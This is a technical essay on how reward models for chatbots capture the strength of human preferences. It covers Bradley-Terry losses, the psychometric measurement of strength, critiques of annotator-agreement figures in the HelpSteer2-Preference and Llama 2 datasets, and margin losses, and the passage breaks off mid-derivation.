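# Preference strength in reward model training

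## What does a plain comparison reveal about how much better an answer is?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the quality of an answer to a prompt with a single number. Companies that build chatbots need one because they have no formula for much of what they want from an answer, such as tact or the right amount of detail. They usually train it on comparisons, in which a person or a language model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training adjusts the reward model until the picked answers tend to get the higher scores.

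Each label records which answer was preferred, but not the preference strength, meaning how much better that answer is. A corrected comma and a corrected drug dose both enter the dataset as one win. Several research groups have tried to add this information, by asking annotators for it or by copying the score differences of another model, the teacher. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how much about strength can already be inferred from plain comparisons. More can be inferred than one might expect, if one accepts some strong assumptions about how people disagree.

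### From picks to numbers

Reward models are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the method into three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to comparisons between answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. The reward model is usually also a language model, with one small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a number.

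Annotators often report how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie from early RLHF work. The researchers who used the eight-point scale reduced the grades to a win or loss before training. So strength is often lost at the training stage rather than during collection, though how reliable such grades are is a separate question.

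To turn wins into numbers, most developers use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive weight and sets the chance that A beats B at A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If we write each weight as e^r, where the reward r can be any number, and divide through by A's weight, we get

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

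where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Only the reward gap r(A) − r(B) enters. The pairwise loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the negative log of the probability that this formula gives to the answer the annotator chose:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Nothing in the loss mentions strength. Strength can still get in through repetition. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 of them pick A. Widening the gap lowers the loss on the 73 labels and raises it on the other 27, and the two effects balance where the gap equals log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. The dissenters hold the gap in place. Other levels of agreement correspond to other gaps:

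| Share who prefer A | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 95% | 3 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |

The method works best near the top of the table. With 100 labels on a pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2 when the true gap is 1. It rises to about 1.0 when the true gap is 4.6, because at 99% agreement the estimate depends on about one dissenting label. With ten labels and a true gap of 2, all ten annotators will agree about 28% of the time, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite.

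### One label per pair

Real datasets mostly have one label per pair, so each pair's labels are automatically unanimous. The loss on a single label always falls as the gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10. If the model can set each pair's gap separately, the best gap is infinite for every pair, whether the winning answer was slightly or vastly better.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same pairwise loss to the language model itself, with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove that if no answer appears in more than one pair and each answer has its own parameter, every DPO optimum has an infinite reward gap between the two answers in every training pair. DPO has a setting meant to keep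 the model near its starting point, which can slow the drift to infinity but not prevent it. Fisch and colleagues point out that real training comes close to these conditions, with one or a few labels per pair and billions of parameters. A separate reward model with a free score for every answer would have the same problem, since it has the same loss.

Trained reward models give finite gaps partly because of regularisation, meaning anything that keeps the model from fitting its data perfectly. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. An explicit penalty has a similar effect that is easier to calculate. If the penalty added to the loss on a single label is 0.05 times the squared gap, the total is lowest at a gap of 1.6. If the developer picks a penalty ten times smaller, the best gap for the same label doubles to 3.4.

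A reward model can also learn about strength by generalising across pairs. Imagine 1,000 different prompts, each with two answers that differ only in whether they cite a source, and one label for each pair. In 731 pairs the annotator picks the answer with the source. If the reward model has a separate score for every answer, training pushes all 1,000 score gaps towards infinity, 269 of them in the wrong direction. If it has a single weight for "cites a source", training sets that weight to 1, the same value that 1,000 labels on one pair would have given if they had split the same way. The model has then learned about strength even though no pair was labelled twice. However, the weight is an average. If sources matter a great deal in medical answers and hardly at all in recipes, only a model that distinguishes between those pairs can learn the difference. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025)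 write in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF must "rely entirely on the model's generalization between comparisons" to learn strength.

### Three things that people call strength

Suppose the data are perfect, with as many labels as we want on every pair. The gap is then well defined, but we still have to ask what it measures.

The Bradley-Terry model bases the gap between two answers only on the share of people who prefer one to the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two pairs of answers. In the first, the answers are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Practically everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the model assigns them the same large gap, even though the difference in quality is trivial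 in the first pair and enormous in the second.

An annotator's confidence is distinct from both the Bradley-Terry gap and the difference in quality. When people choose between a formal and a chatty reply, each may be quite sure while the group splits evenly, which makes the Bradley-Terry gap zero. When a layperson compares two long legal memos, one of which gets a filing deadline wrong, the difference in quality is large, but the annotator may still be guessing.

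These three quantities (difference in quality, share of people who agree, one person's confidence) often move together, so researchers use one as a stand-in for another. Kaufmann and colleagues use both annotator agreement and response time, since people tend to decide faster when they care more. They warn that such signals are noisy and confounded, for instance because some annotators are quicker than others. Their method therefore compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's own labels. The pairwise loss by itself targets the share of people who agree, so anyone who reads its gaps as differences in quality is assuming that agreement and quality go together.

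### What the data fix and what they leave open

Some of a reward model's output is arbitrary even with unlimited data. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the gaps between those rewards unchanged, so the predicted preferences don't change either. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this holds even when a different constant is added for each prompt. This happens because annotators never compare answers to different prompts. So a raw reward of 4 for a poem and 2 for an answer to a tax question does not show that the poem is the better answer.

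*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the quality of an answer as uncertain and derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. In that case, the preference probability is σ(μ/s), where μ is the average gap in quality between the two answers and s is the scale of the noise. Comparisons reveal only the ratio μ/s, so a reward gap of 1 means that the average quality gap equals the noise scale. If annotators were half as noisy, the same two answers would have a reward gap of 2.

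The noise in judging varies between comparisons, so no single constant can convert every gap into a difference in real quality. Suppose the spelling correction is worth 0.2 on some scale of real quality, and the noise in judging it is only 0.04 because anyone can see a misspelt word. Suppose the medical correction is worth 100 on the same scale, with noise of 20. Both ratios are 5, so both pairs get 99.3% agreement and the reward model cannot distinguish them.

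*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if annotators attend more closely to some pairs than to others, and also have default leanings unrelated to quality, then any set of rewards can reproduce the observed choice frequencies, given suitable defaults. If attention is uneven but there are no default leanings, any set of rewards that ranks each pair the way the majority does will still fit. The comparisons then reveal only which answer is better, not by how much, and neither more labels nor a bigger reward model changes this. This is a worst case, since it lets attention vary freely from pair to pair. Some restriction on the noise is reasonable, but it has to come from outside the comparisons.

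### When the size of a gap matters

Some uses of a reward model don't require knowing how much better one answer is than another. A system that generates sixteen answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward uses only the order of the rewards. Changing the rewards in any way that preserves their order would not change which answer the user sees.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, maximises average reward, which depends on how large the rewards are. Suppose a prompt has a good, a mediocre and a bad answer, and there are two policies (language models viewed as sets of probabilities over answers). The cautious policy always gives the mediocre answer, while the bold policy gives the good answer 90% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time.

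| | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Cautious policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Reward function 2 | 2 | 1 | −20 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Both reward functions rank the answers identically but favour different policies. Kaufmann and colleagues motivate their work with such a choice, between a safe action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic.

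If the language model could give the good answer every time, the two reward functions would agree again. The size of the gap between rewards matters because training involves tradeoffs. In practice, RLHF penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model. Zhao shows that the best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 2.7, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by about 20.

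The formula also shows which errors of scale are harmless. If every reward is twice as large as it should be, the developer can double β and get the same policy. But no setting of β can correct rewards that are twice too large on spelling and right on medicine. The arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels out because it raises the average reward of every policy by the same amount.

### Can order alone identify the best policy?

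Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that sees only which answer won can always find the best model among those it could produce. In their proof, two language models differ on only two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and model 2 is better on the second. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better but disagree on which prompt matters more, so one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. Their comparisons are identical, so any such algorithm returns the same model to both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model.

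Of 100 validation examples tracked through a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell. So training was trading higher loss on some prompts for lower loss on others, without any information about which prompts were worth more.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that a given pair always gets the same label, so repeating a comparison adds no information. In the Bradley-Terry model, people are inconsistent, and more so when the gap between two answers is small. If people do behave this way, win rates indicate how much better one answer is than the other.

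Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give the mathematics behind this reply in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* If the true preference probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry form, the reward function that minimises the pairwise loss recovers them on the pairs that the data cover, and the reward gaps follow from the probabilities. They also bound the error for a finite dataset. The bound requires connectivity, but not repeated labels on any pair. Roughly, connectivity means that if two candidate reward functions differ on the answers one cares about, they must also differ on the pairs that annotators compared, because otherwise the labels cannot be used to choose between them. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that rewards are bounded, which rules out unbounded gaps by assumption.

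Statisticians had already proved similar results for tournaments, where each player meets many opponents. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces that work back to Ford in 1957 and explains that it does not directly apply to a single network that must score every possible prompt and answer.

So the reply works if the Bradley-Terry form holds. If it doesn't, training still settles on the reward gaps that come closest to fitting. Pukdee and colleagues show this with simulated data, where they know the truth. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the rewards converged on the same target whether or not the form held. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points when the form held, but levelled off at 6.6 when it didn't. Gaps can therefore be stable without being correct. Pukdee and colleagues also warn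 that the form may not hold when someone made the better answer by editing the worse one, for example by correcting a typo.

Whitfill and Slocum anticipate part of the reply. They object that real pairs have only one label each, but the reply seems right on this point, since varied pairs can substitute for repeated ones. Their other objection, the spelling error, still holds because no number of comparisons can distinguish a small obvious improvement from a large obvious one.

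Very large gaps are hard to measure from comparisons, even if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. In the earlier example, the bold policy averages 1.2 and beats the cautious one if the bad answer has a reward of −6, but loses if that reward is −20. To tell these cases apart by comparing the mediocre answer with the bad one, we would have to distinguish one dissenter in about 1,100 from one in 1.3 billion. Indirect comparisons through answers of intermediate quality could help. But nearly everyone agrees about the catastrophic answers that make the size of a gap important, and near-unanimous agreement gives little information about that size.

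Where comparisons fall short, researchers can ask annotators directly how much better one answer is. Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgements from five annotators, who stated how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. On a small shared set, annotators matched each other about 67% of the time. A model fitted to these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model fitted to wins alone. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model fitted to the amounts also learns their typical size, which would lower the error even if the amounts were mostly noise. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the noise around each gap between answers is logistic, but makes no assumption about how the gaps themselves are distributed. It could therefore still be right even though the stated amounts do not follow a logistic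 distribution, contrary to what Whitfill and Slocum argue.

In Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, few enough for a person to say which model was better overall. Training on payment amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, while DPO, which uses only which answer won, still selected it in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts selected the preferred model 92% of the time. The researchers chose this design after it looked promising in a pilot, so the result may somewhat overstate the advantage of using amounts.

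### Two kinds of calibration

All this means that a reward model's gaps can be right in one sense and wrong in another, and the word "calibrated" covers both.

Probability calibration is how closely predicted preference probabilities match how often people prefer each answer. Among all the pairs where the model gives one answer a 73% chance, people should choose that answer 73% of the time. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which is the absolute difference between average confidence and observed accuracy within groups of similarly confident predictions, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. If a model makes 500 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80% right, and another 500 at 60% confidence and gets 62% right, its ECE is half of 10 points plus half of 2 points, or 6 points. A model that correctly predicts a 73% split will look underconfident if the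 test labels each pair with the majority's choice, because the majority favours the same answer every time.

Scale calibration is how well the sizes of reward gaps match real differences in quality across prompts. It is much harder to check because nobody has a dataset of real differences in quality. For simulated data, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between true and predicted gap sizes, ignoring which answer is ahead. In their simulations, it fell as they shuffled the sizes but stayed steady when they only flipped which answer was ahead. Calibration error did not separate these two kinds of mistake.

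A model can pass either test and fail the other. A model that gives both the spelling correction and the medical correction a gap of 4.6 has perfect probability calibration if 99% of people prefer each, but its gaps badly misrepresent how much each correction improves the answer. If a model's gaps are all correct and we double them, they stay in proportion to the real differences in quality, so the correlation is still perfect. But where 73% of people agree, the model now predicts 88%.

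## How well can people report the strength of a preference?

If plain comparisons don't show how much better one answer is than another, researchers can ask the annotators. Psychologists have studied how people judge strength for about a century, mostly using handwriting samples, sounds and survey items. They worked out what conditions these judgements must meet to count as measurements, and found that people use the same scale in very different ways.

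### Distance from confusion

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, describes a way to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. The method relies on people's judgments being inconsistent. The same specimen looks slightly better on some occasions and slightly worse on others, and Thurstone called the spread of these impressions its discriminal dispersion. The closer two specimens are in quality, the more often judges pick the worse one, so the rate of these errors indicates how much the specimens differ.

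To make this exact, let S1 and S2 be the average impressions of two specimens, σ1 and σ2 their dispersions, and r the correlation between the two impressions when a judge sees the specimens together. The difference between the impressions has an average of S1 − S2 and a standard deviation of √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2). The judge prefers specimen 1 whenever that difference is above zero. Thurstone defines the scale so that impressions follow a normal curve, which means that the share of judgements in favour of specimen 1 determines how many standard deviations the average difference lies above zero. If we call that number x12, the law is

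S1 − S2 = x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

In the simplest case, all specimens have the same dispersion and the impressions are uncorrelated. The distance is then 1.41 times x12, in units of that dispersion. If 76% of judgements favour specimen 1, the distance is 1, and if 92% do, it is 2. Replacing the normal curve with a logistic one gives the Bradley-Terry model, apart from the choice of unit.

When dispersions are unequal, judges can agree equally often about differences of different sizes, as they did with the spelling and medical corrections. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, a companion paper by Thurstone, gives the example of three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, each better than the last and harder to judge. B's dispersion is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's. If B is 1 unit better than A and C is 1.5 units better than B, judges will prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B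 just as often, although the second difference is 50% larger. Thurstone thought that assuming equal dispersions was reasonable for lifted weights but doubtful for English compositions, which are closer to what chatbots produce.

Comparing A directly with C hardly exposes the problem. Someone who wrongly assumed equal dispersions would expect C to win 86.6% of the time. The true figure is 84.5%, and telling the two apart would take more than a thousand judgements.

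The full law can handle unequal dispersions if judges compare enough specimens. Five specimens give ten pairs and so ten equations. If one specimen sets the zero point and the unit, and the correlation is the same for every pair, there are nine unknowns (four values, four dispersions and the correlation). Most preference datasets have two answers per prompt, which gives only one equation for three unknowns.

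Thurstone derived the law for a single judge who compares the same pair many times. Applying it to a group assumes that the group's impressions also form a normal curve, which he considered safe unless the group is "split in some curious way" by prejudices. Annotators would break this assumption if one camp liked formal replies and another liked chatty ones.

### What the numbers on a scale allow

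Annotators can also report strength directly, for example by choosing between "slightly better", "better" and "much better", so strength doesn't have to be inferred from confusion. But it's unclear which calculations are valid on these grades. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order matters, so the numbers can be replaced with any others that keep the order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. The only changes that lose no information are multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each. Medians are meaningful on both scales, but means and standard deviations require an interval scale.

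Suppose annotators compare two new chatbots with an old one, on three prompts each. The first chatbot is "better" all three times. The second is "slightly better" twice and "much better" once. If "slightly better", "better" and "much better" count as 1, 2 and 3, the first chatbot has the higher mean, at 2 against 1.7. If they count as 1, 2 and 10, the second has the higher mean, at 4 against 2. The first chatbot has the higher median either way. If the grades are only ordinal, there is no reason to prefer one set of numbers over the other, so comparing the means is meaningless.

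Stevens did not want to ban such averages, because he conceded that they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps between grades are unequal. Statisticians have objected even to this milder rule. Velleman and Wilkinson argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who use Stevens's classification to decide which statistics are allowed ignore long-standing criticisms. Whoever is right about statistics in general, a developer who puts 1, 2 and 3 into a training objective assumes something about the size of the steps, and that assumption can be false.

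Stevens also noted that dates have only an interval scale, because the starting year is arbitrary, while one period of time can properly be called twice as long as another. Answer quality is like a date in this respect, and preference strength is like a period of time. If quality has an interval scale, then strength has a true zero, where two answers are equally good, and it makes sense to say that one preference is twice as strong as another.

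### Asking which difference is larger

People can give the information needed for an interval scale without producing a number. *Basic Measurement Theory*, a mathematical treatment of psychological scales, starts from judgements about whether the difference between a and b is larger than the difference between c and d. These judgements must be consistent with one another, or no set of quality scores can reproduce them. For example, if a person ranks four answers and says that the gap between the first and second is larger than the gap between the third and fourth, they must also judge the gap between the first and third to be larger than the gap between the second and fourth.

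The theorem also requires that between any two items there is one exactly halfway, and that enough small steps eventually cover any large difference. Under these conditions, the items can be assigned numbers whose differences reproduce every judgement. Any two such assignments differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, so the judgements determine an interval scale.

The numbers are less certain when there are only a few answers. If the best of three answers is set to 1 and the worst to 0, and the gap between the best and the middle is the larger one, we know only that the middle answer is below 0.5. Adding more answers narrows the range. Another solution in *Basic Measurement Theory* is to build a standard set of items with equal steps between neighbours and then place new items between them, as a chemist weighs a substance against a set of known weights.

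Researchers can compare differences in preference in several ways. One is to ask whether a person would pay more to replace a with b than to replace c with d. Whitfill and Slocum did something close to this when they asked annotators for payment amounts. Another way is to count how often people choose one item over the other in each pair, and to treat the more lopsided pair as the larger difference. Thurstone's handwriting example shows how this second method can fail.

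MACBETH, a procedure from decision analysis, applies the theory in an interview. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal et al., 2025) describes it as a way to get numerical value scales from verbal comparisons of how attractive the options are. The interviewer presents two options at a time and asks whether the difference in attractiveness is very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. Software then looks for scores that fit the answers, so that, for example, every "strong" difference is larger than every "moderate" one. If A is weakly better than B, B is weakly better than C, and A is only very weakly better than C, no scores fit, and the person has to revise an answer. If A is moderately better than B, B is weakly better than C, and A is strongly better than C, the scores 5, 2 and 0 fit, but so do 3, 1 and 0. The person therefore looks at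 the proposed scale and adjusts it.

Annotators of chatbot answers have no such consistency check, since they usually grade one pair and move on. Chittepu and colleagues propose a simpler task, in which the annotator sees two pairs of answers, possibly from different prompts, and says which preference is stronger. This could add information that ordinary comparisons lack, because a person who sees the corrected spelling error next to the corrected medical advice can say which correction matters more. However, the annotator has to read four answers to produce one label. Chittepu and colleagues took their labels from existing scores and from a language model, so they did not test how reliably people make these judgments.

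### Ratings, rankings and best-worst choices

Survey researchers have spent decades comparing ways to ask about the strength of a preference. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) used an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. Interviewers asked respondents to judge 13 qualities a child might have, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. One randomly chosen group rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The other respondents picked the three most and three least desirable qualities, and then the most and least desirable of those six.

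*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a detailed report on the experiment, gives results for 973 parents. For the group as a whole, the average ratings and average rankings put the qualities in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.966.

Whether parents ranked or rated the values made a large difference at the individual level. In the rankings, parents who favoured independence cared less about conformity. In the ratings, parents who gave high marks to independence also tended to give high marks to conformity, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two underlying factors. The report's explanation is that some parents rate nearly everything as important and others don't. Education, income and other background characteristics explained 44% of the variation in the preference for independence over conformity in the rankings, but only 27% in the ratings, even after a correction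 for this habit.

The experiment is more convincing about the weakness of the ratings than about the accuracy of the rankings. A parent who moves one quality up must move another down, so rankings create negative correlations even among people who rank at random. The statistical model for the rankings also fitted the data poorly. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) presents evidence that ratings are more valid than rankings. Survey researchers had often assumed that the correlations between values would be the same under any method. Krosnick and Alwin tested this assumption in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* after the parental data suggested otherwise.

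Best-worst scaling is a compromise between ratings and rankings. The annotator sees four items and picks the best and the worst. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains, these two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the middle two items. Each item's score is the fraction of times annotators chose it as best minus the fraction they chose it as worst, according to *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017). Twice as many sets as items is enough for reliable scores, and each item then appears in eight sets on average. If annotators choose an item as best in five of its eight sets and worst in one, its score is 0.5.

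*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared the two methods for measuring the intensity of sentiment in text. For the same total number of annotations, best-worst scaling gave significantly more reliable scores, and its advantage was clearest with about five annotations per item or fewer. The finding is relevant to reward models because their preference datasets usually have that few annotations per item.

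Reliable scores can still have the wrong spacing. An item that beats everything else in the pool gets a best-worst score of 1, whether it is narrowly or far ahead of the rest. Like the Bradley-Terry model, best-worst scaling infers distance from how consistently an item wins.

### Why response styles distort strength more than direction

Psychologists use the term response style for a person's habitual way of using a scale, whatever the question. Some people avoid the ends of the scale and others favour them. Suppose two annotators grade the same four pairs from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which answer is better:

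| Pair | Cautious annotator | Emphatic annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 |

The annotators always agree on which answer is better but never on how much better. In effect, each annotator multiplies the felt difference by a personal factor before choosing a grade. A positive factor changes the size of the difference but not its sign, so this habit doesn't affect plain comparisons.

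Rating each answer separately adds another distortion. A generous annotator rates every answer higher than a strict one does. Subtracting one rating from the other removes this generosity, as long as the scale has room for both ratings, but not the personal factor. If the annotator gives both answers the top rating, the difference is zero and doesn't show which answer they prefer. In surveys of values, people put fewer ratings at the top of the scale if they first pick the most and least important items.

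These habits would do less harm if every annotator graded every pair, but in practice annotators grade different pairs. If the cautious annotator grades the medical questions and the emphatic one grades the recipes, the dataset will show stronger preferences about recipes, and a reward model can't distinguish this effect of the annotators from a real difference in preference strength.

A simple correction is to divide each grade by the annotator's average grade, ignoring signs. The cautious annotator's grades become 0.8, 0.8, 1.6 and −0.8, and the emphatic annotator's become 0.8, 1.2, 1.2 and −0.8, so the two sets are much closer to each other. But the correction assumes the annotators saw similar mixtures of pairs. If the medical answers differ more than the recipes, dividing by each annotator's average will erase that difference along with the response style. Randomly assigning pairs to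 annotators solves this problem, but it also sends medical questions to people who can't judge them.

### Agreement on strength in HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes one of the best-documented datasets with strength labels for chatbot answers. Annotators hired through Scale AI first rated two answers to each prompt separately, on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then compared the answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero because the researchers wanted annotators to choose between the answers, though annotators could reject both as invalid.

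Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers measured their agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which compares the average squared difference between two annotators' grades with the difference expected by chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed squared difference) / (squared difference expected by chance)

The raw grades had a kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues call this moderate and take it as a sign that agreeing on both the direction and strength of a preference is hard.

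They then filtered the data by keeping the three closest grades for each pair and dropping the rest as outliers. If these three still spanned more than two points, they discarded the pair. For example, grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be discarded. This filter removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Next they averaged the three grades, rounded to the nearest whole number, and discarded the 22% of pairs where the result was 0. Kappa rose to 0.878, and 7,118 pairs remained.

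The final kappa of 0.878 makes the strength labels look more reliable than they are, because the filters select for agreement. Any three grades that survive both filters must point in the same direction. Since the scale has no zero, three grades that point in different directions but span only two points must all be −1 or 1, and they are removed because their average rounds to 0. If three annotators graded every pair at random, a quarter of the pairs would survive, and their grades would agree perfectly on direction and not at all on strength. Their kappa would still be about 0.86, barely below the reported figure. The 0.86 would change with how common each grade is, but a kappa in this range is compatible with very little agreement on strength.

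The raw kappa of 0.489 is a better guide, though it also mixes agreement about which answer is better with agreement about how much better it is. It penalises two annotators who choose −1 and 1 as much as two who choose 1 and 3, since the grades are two points apart in each case, even though the second pair agree on which answer is better.

This kind of filtering also discards the dissenting votes that limit reward gaps. The remaining pairs all have unanimous labels, so information about the size of a gap can come only from the reported strength or from generalisation across pairs.

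There is better evidence that the grades carry information. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the overall preference and the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings. Agreement about which answer was better could account for much of that, but the strengths also match. The helpfulness ratings differed by three or four points for 93.4% of strong preferences, and by one point, the most common difference, for 58% of slight preferences. The main weakness is that the same people gave both kinds of judgement, one right after the other. An annotator who has just rated two answers 1 and 5 will call the second one much better, so the correlation is stronger evidence that annotators are self-consistent than that their judgements are right.

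Wang and colleagues also looked at pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Annotators still showed a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of these pairs, which the researchers take as support for the idea that comparisons can detect finer differences than ratings. That is plausible, since two answers can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. But some of these preferences would arise by chance. If the answers were truly equal and each annotator had to pick one as slightly better at random, three annotators would all pick the same one 25% of the time. With five annotators, at least three would always pick the same one, and the filter would keep those three. So the 45.5% is weak evidence without a breakdown by the number of annotators.

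Annotators also preferred the second answer slightly more often than the first, in 41.6% of pairs compared with 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that people favour what they read last. If people do favour what they read last, this would mostly affect close pairs, where a small bias is enough to change which answer they prefer.

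### Does a grade keep its meaning?

Annotators' standards could change over time, even if they agreed perfectly in any given week. This may have happened with the data behind Meta's Llama 2 chatbot. For *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from about 5,600 to about 249,000 comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers, and then said whether it was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Over the weeks, the lowest grade became much more common and the highest became rarer.

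Touvron and colleagues attribute this to improvements in the chatbot. Each new version supplied answers for later batches, and two good answers are harder to tell apart than two mediocre ones. If they are right, the grades kept their meaning while the answers became closer in quality.

The opposite possibility is that annotators grade relative to what they have seen recently. After a month of comparing closely matched responses, they might see a modest improvement as significant. If annotators adjusted completely, each grade would keep roughly the same share of the data however good the chatbot became. The shares changed a lot, which rules out complete adjustment, but annotators may still have adjusted partially, because the shift might have been even larger with fixed standards.

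Touvron and colleagues also asked annotators to move from simple prompts to complex ones, and they kept adding annotators, who brought their own response styles. The lowest grade combines a judgement about the answers ("negligibly better") with the annotator's uncertainty ("unsure"). As prompts became harder, more annotators may have missed large differences between answers. This would produce the same trend as a better chatbot, but the labels would understate the differences.

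The grades still reflect some judgments that annotators share. Touvron and colleagues report that people agreed more often about which answer was better when the difference was clearer. But this would also be true if annotators used "significantly better" for a large gap in the first week and a moderate one in the fourteenth, so it doesn't show that the grades kept the same meaning over time.

A developer could test whether annotators' grades drift over time by including some pairs from the first batch in every later one, without telling the annotators, and checking whether the grades change. If they do, the developer could correct later batches by the amount of the drift. Without such a check, assigning the same number to "significantly better" throughout the dataset assumes that a changing group of people applied the grade consistently across hundreds of thousands of judgements, even as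 the prompts became more difficult.

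## How do margins, weights and soft labels put strength into the loss?

A developer who trusts the annotators' grades and wants to train on them has to change the pairwise loss, which has no place for a grade. The simplest options are to subtract a number from the reward gap (a margin), multiply the loss by a number (a weight), or replace the label "A is better" with a probability (a soft label). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) calls all three heuristics, because developers pick the numbers by hand and have no model of how people choose a grade. That is true of the numbers, but each option still implies something about what a grade means, as a small example shows.

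Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B, and write d for r(A) − r(B). Each label for A adds −log σ(d) to the pairwise loss, and each label for B adds −log σ(−d). The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as d changes, determines how hard each label pulls on the gap. A label for A pulls d up with a force of σ(−d), and a label for B pulls it down with a force of σ(d). Training settles where the two balance:

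0.75 × σ(−d) = 0.25 × σ(d)

This gives σ(d) = 0.75, so d = log 3, or about 1.10. A label's pull never exceeds 1, and it shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows, from 0.5 at a tie to 0.05 at a lead of 3.

### Margins widen the gap

Touvron and colleagues introduced the margin loss to reward modelling in their work on Llama 2:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Touvron and colleagues wanted the reward model to score two answers further apart when annotators saw a bigger difference between them. They tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and then larger margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

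With a margin m, the pull of a label is σ(m − gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. When the gap equals the margin, the pull is still 0.5, the same as at a tie under the pairwise loss, so the margin is neither a target nor a strict minimum. If all the labels agree and nothing else limits the gap, the best gap is still infinite.

If the labels disagree, the margin changes where they balance. Suppose every annotator gives the same grade, whichever answer they prefer, so that every label has the margin m. The pulls balance when

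0.75 × σ(m − d) = 0.25 × σ(m + d)

With x = e^d and M = e^m, the two logistic functions become M/(M + x) and Mx/(Mx + 1), so 3(Mx + 1) = x(M + x). This simplifies to x² − 2Mx − 3 = 0, whose positive solution is x = M + √(M² + 3).

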